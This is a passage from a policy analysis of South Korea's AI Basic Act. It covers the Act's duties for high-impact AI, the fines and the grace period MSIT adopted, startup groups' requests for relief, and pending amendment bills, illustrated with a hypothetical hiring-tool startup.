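| 35 | Companies that build high-impact AI into products | Try to assess the effects on people's basic rights in advance |
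| 36 | Foreign companies above a set size | Appoint a representative in South Korea |

An AI system counts as high-impact only if it could significantly affect people and is used in a field listed in Article 2. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation, gives the fields as energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, transport, public services, school assessment, and decisions about individuals such as hiring and lending. The government can add other fields by decree.

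Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with more computation than a threshold set in the decree. The September 2025 draft proposed a threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), far more than a typical startup could afford.

Sources differ on how binding Article 35 is. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) says the article requires companies to assess the effects of high-impact AI on rights. Shin & Kim writes that they "must endeavor" to do so, and the privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min told Andrews that the Act encourages such assessments but doesn't require them. Companies have a commercial reason to carry one out, because public bodies must give priority to high-impact products that have been through an assessment.

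Under Article 40, MSIT can demand documents and inspect a company if it suspects a breach or receives a complaint. Article 43 caps administrative fines at 30 million won (about 20,000 US dollars). MSIT can fine a company for failing to tell users in advance that a service uses AI, failing to appoint a required representative, or ignoring an order to stop or correct a breach. A company with a poor risk management plan would therefore get an order first and a fine only if it disobeyed. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches.

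Articles 13 to 26 contain the support measures, which cover research, training data, data centres, test facilities, skilled workers and expansion abroad. Article 16 lets the government help companies pay for adopting AI. Article 17 requires it to give small and medium-sized companies priority in AI support, and Article 18 authorises training and help with financing for founders. A later amendment added Article 17-2, on the cost of using AI products (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). Most of these articles permit spending without fixing an amount, so their value to startups depends on each year's budget.

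ITIF wants the National Assembly to remove the Act's priority for small companies, arguing that large ones account for most AI investment and have the scale to export. The priority gives startups a benefit that large companies don't get, which could divide KSF because it has had both as members.

### Example: a hiring tool built on another company's model

Suppose a Seoul startup with 15 employees sells a tool that reads job applications, ranks the candidates and writes a short assessment of each. The startup pays a US company for access to the underlying language model.

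The startup is an AI business operator even though it has not trained a model of its own. In *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, the lawyer 이 (2026) gives the similar example of an online shop that connects its customer service chatbot to an outside language model.

Before launch, the startup has to check whether its tool is high-impact. It probably is, because Article 2 lists employment assessments and a ranking that decides who gets an interview could significantly affect someone's rights. A tool that only scheduled interviews would probably not be high-impact. If the startup is unsure, it can ask MSIT.

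Article 31 then requires the startup to tell its users that the tool runs on AI and to label the written assessments as AI-generated. Article 34 takes more work, starting with a plan for risks such as the tool marking down women who have taken career breaks. The startup must be able to explain the system and give an overview of the training data, which depends on what the US company will disclose. It must also write a plan for protecting users, have a person oversee the tool, and document all of this. Under Article 35 it should try to assess the tool's effects on applicants' rights, which would also help it sell to public agencies.

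The US company is primarily responsible for meeting the duties for very large systems if its model is above the threshold, and for appointing a representative in South Korea if the company is big enough.

These rules give the job applicants limited protection. The Act defines a user as someone who receives an AI product or service, and an "affected person" as someone whose life, safety or basic rights are significantly affected by it. The user here is probably the employer, so the notice under Article 31 would go to the employer and not to the applicant. The employer may have no duties under the Act either, since 이 explains that using AI for internal work does not in itself make a company an operator. Applicants have some protection under the privacy law, which lets people ask for an explanation of fully automated decisions about them.

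### Too heavy or too light?

The Act's penalties are lenient, but its procedures demand more than the minimal standards Bae requested. The hiring startup is unlikely to be fined, but Article 34 would require its 15 employees to do much the same work as a large company. Shin & Kim's summary of the duties lists no exemption for small companies.

Five days after the vote, the research institute of the Korea Internet Corporations Association published a paper calling the Act a promotion law that blocks industry. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*, the institute argued that companies could not tell early in development whether their AI would count as high-impact. The institute also objected that a complaint alone could start an investigation, and that South Korea was following the European Union while the United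 States and Japan left companies more freedom.

Against the first point, Article 2 does list specific fields, and a company can ask MSIT for a decision. This helps the hiring startup, whose field is listed, but it helps less where a product only influences a decision, because the statute does not define a "significant" impact. The Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?* reports that startups were still unsure what counted as high-impact in January 2026, so the association had identified a real problem. Its objection to investigations is weaker on fines, because a complaint cannot lead directly to a fine for breaching Article 34. But even an investigation that finds nothing takes up a small company's time.

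ITIF argues that the Act's method is flawed because the computation used to train a model is a poor guide to the harm it may do, people can easily strip out AI labels, and companies can complete all the paperwork without making their systems safer. It wants ministries to set measurable safety and fairness standards and test whether systems meet them. That might suit startups with good products, but people would first have to agree on what a fair hiring tool is and how to measure fairness. Companies can keep records and provide human oversight without such an agreement.

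Civil society groups thought the Act too light. They included the digital committee of the lawyers' association Minbyun, the Institute for Digital Rights, the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, which submitted a joint opinion on the pending bills on 31 October 2024. Such critics object that the Act does too little for the people AI systems judge. They also object that it prohibits no use of AI, however harmful. For example, the European Union bans most workplace tools that infer emotions from faces, and the European Commission applies the ban to recruitment. In South Korea, a company could sell such a tool for job interviews if it met the duties for high-impact AI.

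The government answered that a basic law sets out general principles and that later laws can deal with particular dangers. Other laws, including those on privacy and sexual deepfakes, still apply. This division is reasonable, but it leaves gaps until lawmakers pass the later laws. One gap concerns employees after they are hired. In the summer of 2026, Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten other lawmakers proposed adding AI that assigns work or manages staff to the high-impact list, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*.

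## What relief did the Forum seek once the Act was passed, and what did startups get?

Startups got a grace period of at least a year from 22 January 2026, during which MSIT generally holds back investigations and fines under the AI Basic Act, but they still have to meet the Act's duties. The best-documented requests for a grace period came from the Korea Internet Corporations Association and from the Democratic Party lawmaker Hwang Jeong-a, who worked with Startup Alliance. KSF may have requested one too, but in its recorded request in January 2026, it asked for clear standards and lower compliance costs.

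### Three kinds of relief

People used "grace period" for three different things in this debate. For a company like the 15-person startup with a hiring tool, the differences matter:

- **Suspending fines.** The startup must still meet its duties. MSIT can still investigate it and order it to correct a breach, but does not impose a fine.
- **Suspending investigations.** MSIT also stops demanding documents and making inspections. The duties remain law, so a bank that buys the tool can still insist on compliance in its contract.
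- **Suspending the duties.** The startup does not have to do anything under the Act until a later date.

MSIT can hold back fines and investigations on its own, but only the National Assembly could postpone the duties, because the Act sets the date they begin.

### Requests for a grace period in 2025

On 25 February 2025, two months after the vote, Park Seong-ho, chair of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, asked lawmakers on the science and ICT committee to go ahead with the support measures but postpone the regulatory parts for a grace period of two to three years. The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* reports that Park also said the association was worried that a complaint alone could trigger an investigation, even if it was a false one from a competitor.

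Later that year, before MSIT had published its draft decree, Hwang and Startup Alliance co-hosted a discussion at the National Assembly on suspending the regulatory provisions for three years. Park Sang-cheol, a law professor at Seoul National University, supported the suspension. He argued that the Act copied the European Union's method of regulating all fields alike, and wanted lawmakers to use the time to redesign it. Other speakers doubted that time alone would help. Venture Square's *Startup Alliance Holds Discussion on 'AI Era'* reports that Jeon Seong-min of Gachon University called the suspension a stopgap, because South Korea would still be weak in AI models and infrastructure. Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly's research service wanted all AI regulation reorganised and complained that sandboxes put too much of the burden of proof on companies.

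*South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), a paper for the Stimson Center, a US think tank, reports that at least one lawmaker proposed delaying the Act until January 2029. That is three years after the Act took effect, so the proposal was probably Hwang's. The National Assembly did not postpone the duties.

At a parliamentary audit on October 29, Hwang proposed suspending investigations and fines for ventures and startups for about three years, and giving companies time to correct a breach before MSIT fined them. MSIT could largely grant this relief itself. The science and ICT minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replied that MSIT was considering a grace period of more than a year for fines. On investigations, Bae accepted that startups felt "significant pressure" but said only that MSIT was considering a suspension, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon*.

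### What KSF asked for

Before the June 2025 presidential election, KSF published *Scale-up Korea*, a set of startup policies for the next government. According to Venture Square's *Korea Startup Forum Announces 'Scale Up Korea'*, Jeong Ji-eun, chief executive of the policy-tracking company Codit, and Lee Hyeon-jae, chief executive of Yes Future, led the task force that wrote it. Both co-chaired KSF's external policy committee.

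KSF made its clearest statement on the Act on 6 January 2026, at a roundtable that Startup Alliance held with Hwang. Choi Ji-young, KSF's chief executive, said that startups often lack the staff and resources to respond to new regulation. The Act therefore needed "reasonable systems, clear standards and interpretations, and support infrastructure that reduces compliance costs", Choi said, according to the Asia Business Daily. This request was milder than Hwang's because it assumed that the duties would apply. But the Act was due to take effect in 16 days, so KSF may have been asking for what it could still get.

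Two other speakers had ties to KSF but did not speak for it. Jeong said it was very hard to tell whether someone had generated a whole work with AI or only edited part of it. She also objected to holding AI companies responsible when users remove a watermark. Choi Sung-jin, KSF's former chief executive, warned that the rules on high-impact AI, labelling and risk management still lacked criteria that companies could apply. Their complaints suggest some of what "clear standards" would have to cover.

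Hwang told the roundtable that the government was trying to include only the minimum necessary regulation, and promised to keep improving the law after it took effect.

### The survey of 101 AI companies

Much of the case for relief rested on a late-2025 survey by Startup Alliance. The Asia Business Daily reports that 2% of the 101 AI startups surveyed were preparing a plan to comply with the Act. Another 48.5% said they did not know the details and were unprepared, and 48.5% knew about the law but were not responding adequately. These percentages correspond to two, 49 and 49 companies, which leaves one unaccounted for.

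The press coverage does not explain how Startup Alliance chose the companies, how many declined to answer, or what else it asked. If the 101 companies were a random sample, the true share with a plan would probably be below 7%, so bias is a bigger concern than the sample size. The companies most worried about the Act may have been the most likely to respond. Respondents also had little reason to say they were ready for the rules when the organisation surveying them was hosting events about postponing them.

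MSIT had not finished the decree or the guidelines when Startup Alliance asked startups about their plans, so a startup without one may have been sensibly waiting to see the rules. An official at the Korea Internet Corporations Association complained that the decree would be final only shortly before the Act took effect, according to The Korea Times' *AI law set to be implemented next month amid biz concerns* (2025).

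The survey is therefore decent evidence that many small AI companies were unprepared, but not that the duties were too heavy, because a company can be unprepared for a rule it can afford to follow. A company that only has to add a notice to its chatbot could have given the same answer as one that needs a full risk management plan.

### The enforcement decree

MSIT released a first draft of the enforcement decree on 8 September 2025 and opened a revised draft for public comment from 12 November to 22 December. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the November version, describes several provisions that would reduce companies' work:

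- A company that meets similar duties under another law, such as the one on digital medical products, counts as having met those under the Act.
- If the developer of a high-impact system has met its duties, the company that offers the system to users counts as having met them too.
- A company need not announce its use of AI where this is obvious, or where it uses the AI only for internal work.
- MSIT may decline to investigate if it already has enough evidence or if someone has complained for an improper purpose.

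The last provision addresses the fear of malicious complaints, but it leaves MSIT to judge the complainant's purpose. The provision on developers may not help the hiring startup much, because the US company that supplies its language model has no obvious reason to write a risk management plan for ranking South Korean job applicants.

Other provisions add work for companies with high-impact AI, which must post the main points of their risk management and user protection plans on their websites, leaving out trade secrets. They must also name the person who oversees the system and keep their records for five years.

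To decide whether a system is high-impact, MSIT considers the field of use, the effect on basic rights, and how severe and frequent the risks are. It normally has 30 days to answer a company that asks for a ruling and can extend this once by another 30, so a startup that updates its product every month could get a ruling on a version it no longer sells. Korea JoongAng Daily's *New sweeping AI law leaves tech industry unsure, unprepared* (2025) reports that the head of one AI startup objected that repeating the procedure for each update would be an "unbearable burden" because companies update AI services constantly.

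KSF's request for clear standards was only partly met. Under MSIT's guidance, a logo or pop-up may be enough for AI output that stays inside a service, while images or videos that users can download need clearer labels. But MSIT issued guidelines the day before the Act took effect. The Asia Business Daily reports that one startup's only policy employee had 420 pages of rules and guidelines to read and could do almost no other work.

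### The grace period MSIT adopted

In November 2025, MSIT promised to suspend only fines, for at least a year. By the time the Act took effect, it had extended the suspension to investigations. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for US exporters, MSIT will generally defer both for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations.

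This is well short of the three years Hwang wanted, though MSIT could still extend it. It also covers companies of every size, so it doesn't give ventures and startups the advantage over Naver and Google that Hwang's October proposal would have.

On 28 January, six days after the Act took effect, KSF, MSIT and the SME ministry held a briefing in Seoul for more than 200 people from AI startups. MSIT explained the Act, and the lawyer Jo Jung-hui discussed how to comply. Government agencies presented support programmes and offered individual consultations. Lee Jin-su, MSIT's director-general for AI policy, confirmed the grace period of at least a year and called the Act "a law focused on promoting the industry, not on regulation". Cho Kyung-won of the SME ministry said it contained only the minimum necessary regulation but acknowledged that startups might find it a burden, according to the Asia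 Business Daily's *"Promotion Over Regulation"... Government Engages Startups as AI Basic Act Takes Effect*.

At the briefing, KSF's members got some of the help Choi Ji-young had asked for three weeks earlier, but the officials announced no changes to the rules.

MSIT also set up a help desk for companies, run by the Korea Software Industry Association. Some startups hesitated to use it because they would have to submit information about their business and technology. By late September 2026 it had received 461 online queries, 212 of them about the duty to disclose and label AI, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. Labelling affects many more products than the rules on high-impact AI, which had been the focus of public debate.

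### Can an investigation hurt without a fine?

A maximum fine of 30 million won would hurt a small startup but rarely put it out of business. Companies worried at least as much about complaints and investigations. An unnamed industry official told Korea JoongAng Daily that the mere possibility of them could hold back business decisions, and that an investigation could damage trust in a brand. A startup negotiating with a hospital or raising money might lose the deal while MSIT was investigating a complaint, even if MSIT later found nothing wrong.

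This is plausible, but the official was predicting the effects of a law that was not yet in force, and gave no example of a company that had lost business this way. The argument supports suspending investigations as well as fines, but it gives weaker support for suspending the duties, because a startup that faces no inspection can prepare at its own pace.

Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, suggested postponing everything from investigations to enforcement unless a serious risk arose from deliberate misconduct or gross negligence. MSIT's exceptions depend instead on how serious the harm is, so it could investigate a startup whose product accidentally killed someone. Lee also noted that the European Commission had moved to delay its own rules for high-risk AI. The EU has since postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital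 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). South Korean companies therefore face comparable duties earlier, though with little enforcement for now.

### Does the grace period leave the public unprotected?

Critics saw the delay as another weakness in an already weak law. The privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min attacked the September 2025 draft of the decree in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. Min quoted a statement in MSIT documents that suspending fines would have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". MSIT also chose not to use the decree to add fields to the high-impact list. Min concluded that only the privacy law had enough force to regulate AI.

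Lee, the Stimson Center author, makes a similar argument using Grok, xAI's chatbot, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photos into sexually explicit ones. Under the Act, Lee writes, xAI would only have to label the images or risk a small fine. Ending the grace period would not change this, because the limit is in the Act itself. The law on sexual violence protects victims better, since it allows up to five years in prison for making such images in order to distribute them.

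The grace period weakens protection more in cases like the hiring tool. Suppose the tool marks down women who have taken career breaks. An applicant who suspects this can complain to MSIT, but MSIT will normally put off an investigation unless it regards the discrimination as a serious human rights violation. If MSIT puts it off, the applicant may never learn why the employer rejected her. The startup still has a legal duty to manage the risk of discrimination, which it would not have had under a full suspension.

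Lee recommends that South Korea phase in enforcement and raise the fines instead of extending the grace period. Phased enforcement could help startups if MSIT began with large companies or the most dangerous uses, but higher fines would hurt startups more than Naver unless the amount depended on revenue.

### KSF asks the government to buy

By the summer of 2026, KSF's most prominent request on AI was about sales. At its AXIS 2026 conference on 11 June, the chair, Kim Jae-won, said startups had ideas and technology but lacked markets and first customers. He wanted the government to become a customer as well as a source of support, and to let dozens or hundreds of companies compete for public contracts. He said public bodies should try products early and stop using those that prove worthless.

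A first public contract gives a startup revenue and a reference to show private buyers. DigitalToday reports that Han Ji-hyung, chief executive of the self-driving company Autonomous A2Z, said early demand in that field came only from the public sector. But public bodies may buy products nobody else wants. Kim's condition that they stop using bad products addresses this risk, but officials may be reluctant to admit they chose badly.

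Mok Seung-hwan of the SME ministry promised a programme in which public bodies would test and buy AI startups' products. MSIT has a large AI budget, but DigitalToday notes that it had so far concentrated on a few companies and fields.

Six weeks later, on 21 July, amendments to the AI Basic Act took effect that direct public bodies to consider AI products and services first, Edaily reports. This is close to what KSF wanted, though an agency can consider a startup's product without buying it. The amendments also provide support for people who have difficulty using AI or are vulnerable to its effects. Another amendment, reported in October, requires organisations to use a public site called AI Hub to share AI training data built through government projects, according to Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (2026). That could help startups that cannot afford to collect their own data.

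### The bills and the redraft

These amendments mostly added support. Lawmakers have also proposed changing companies' duties, and introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. 안 describes several that would affect startups:

| Sponsor | Proposal | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Woo-young (Democratic Party) | No labels where AI only helps with simple edits, such as colour correction | Looser |
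| Lee Hun-gi (Democratic Party) | State that companies may train AI on data that is not personal information | Looser |
| Ahn Cheol-soo (People Power Party) | Developers add machine-readable marks; companies that build services on their models add labels people can recognise | Divides the duty |
| Kim Hyun (Democratic Party) | Companies set limits in advance on what AI agents may do, and manage the risks of connecting them to other systems | Tighter |
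| Kim Sung-won (People Power Party) | The state designates and manages models that threaten national security or public safety | Tighter, for the models it designates |

Kim Woo-young's bill would resolve part of the problem Jeong raised in January, but Kim Hyun's would create new work for startups that build agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Some such rule is likely because the current law has a gap. In November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won said that the Act did not make clear who had which duties, and that it had too few procedures for assigning blame and compensating people when an AI system acting on its own caused an accident, according to 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*.

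MSIT is preparing its own revision. In late March 2026 it set up a study group of about 50 people, with sections for legal scholars, industry and civil society. In September, a smaller group began turning their discussions into draft clauses. An official at the National Information Society Agency, which runs the process, told ZDNet Korea that the smaller group may write two or more versions of a clause where members disagree sharply (*AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*, 2026). MSIT planned to pursue the changes in the fourth quarter, after consulting other agencies.

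The same month, Startup Alliance sent lawmakers a booklet of 12 policy requests, including changes to AI regulation. Its co-head, Lee Gi-dae, asked for rules "proportional to company size and actual risk", according to Money Today's *From AI to entrepreneurial second chances* (2026). The National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates AI policy across the government, moved partly in this direction on 6 November. It decided that regulation of companies should clarify existing standards before adding duties, 김 reports. But it also wants quick legislation where the misuse of AI threatens people's lives or basic rights and existing laws cannot deal with it.

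### Will the grace period run past January 2027?

MSIT promised a grace period of "at least" one year, so it does not automatically end on 22 January 2027. Lee treated an extension as an open question in July 2026, and MSIT does not appear to have announced a decision by early December.

The schedule for the guidelines gives startups a good argument for more time. MSIT is revising its criteria for high-impact AI and aims to finish in January 2027, or by the end of June at the latest, according to 서울신문's *[단독] "AI 늦출 여유 없다"…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). If MSIT resumes investigations in January but publishes the criteria in June, it could inspect a startup under standards it is about to replace. MSIT could avoid this by extending the grace period only for high-impact AI and enforcing the simpler duty to label AI output. However, queries to its help desk suggest that many companies are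 still unsure about labels too.
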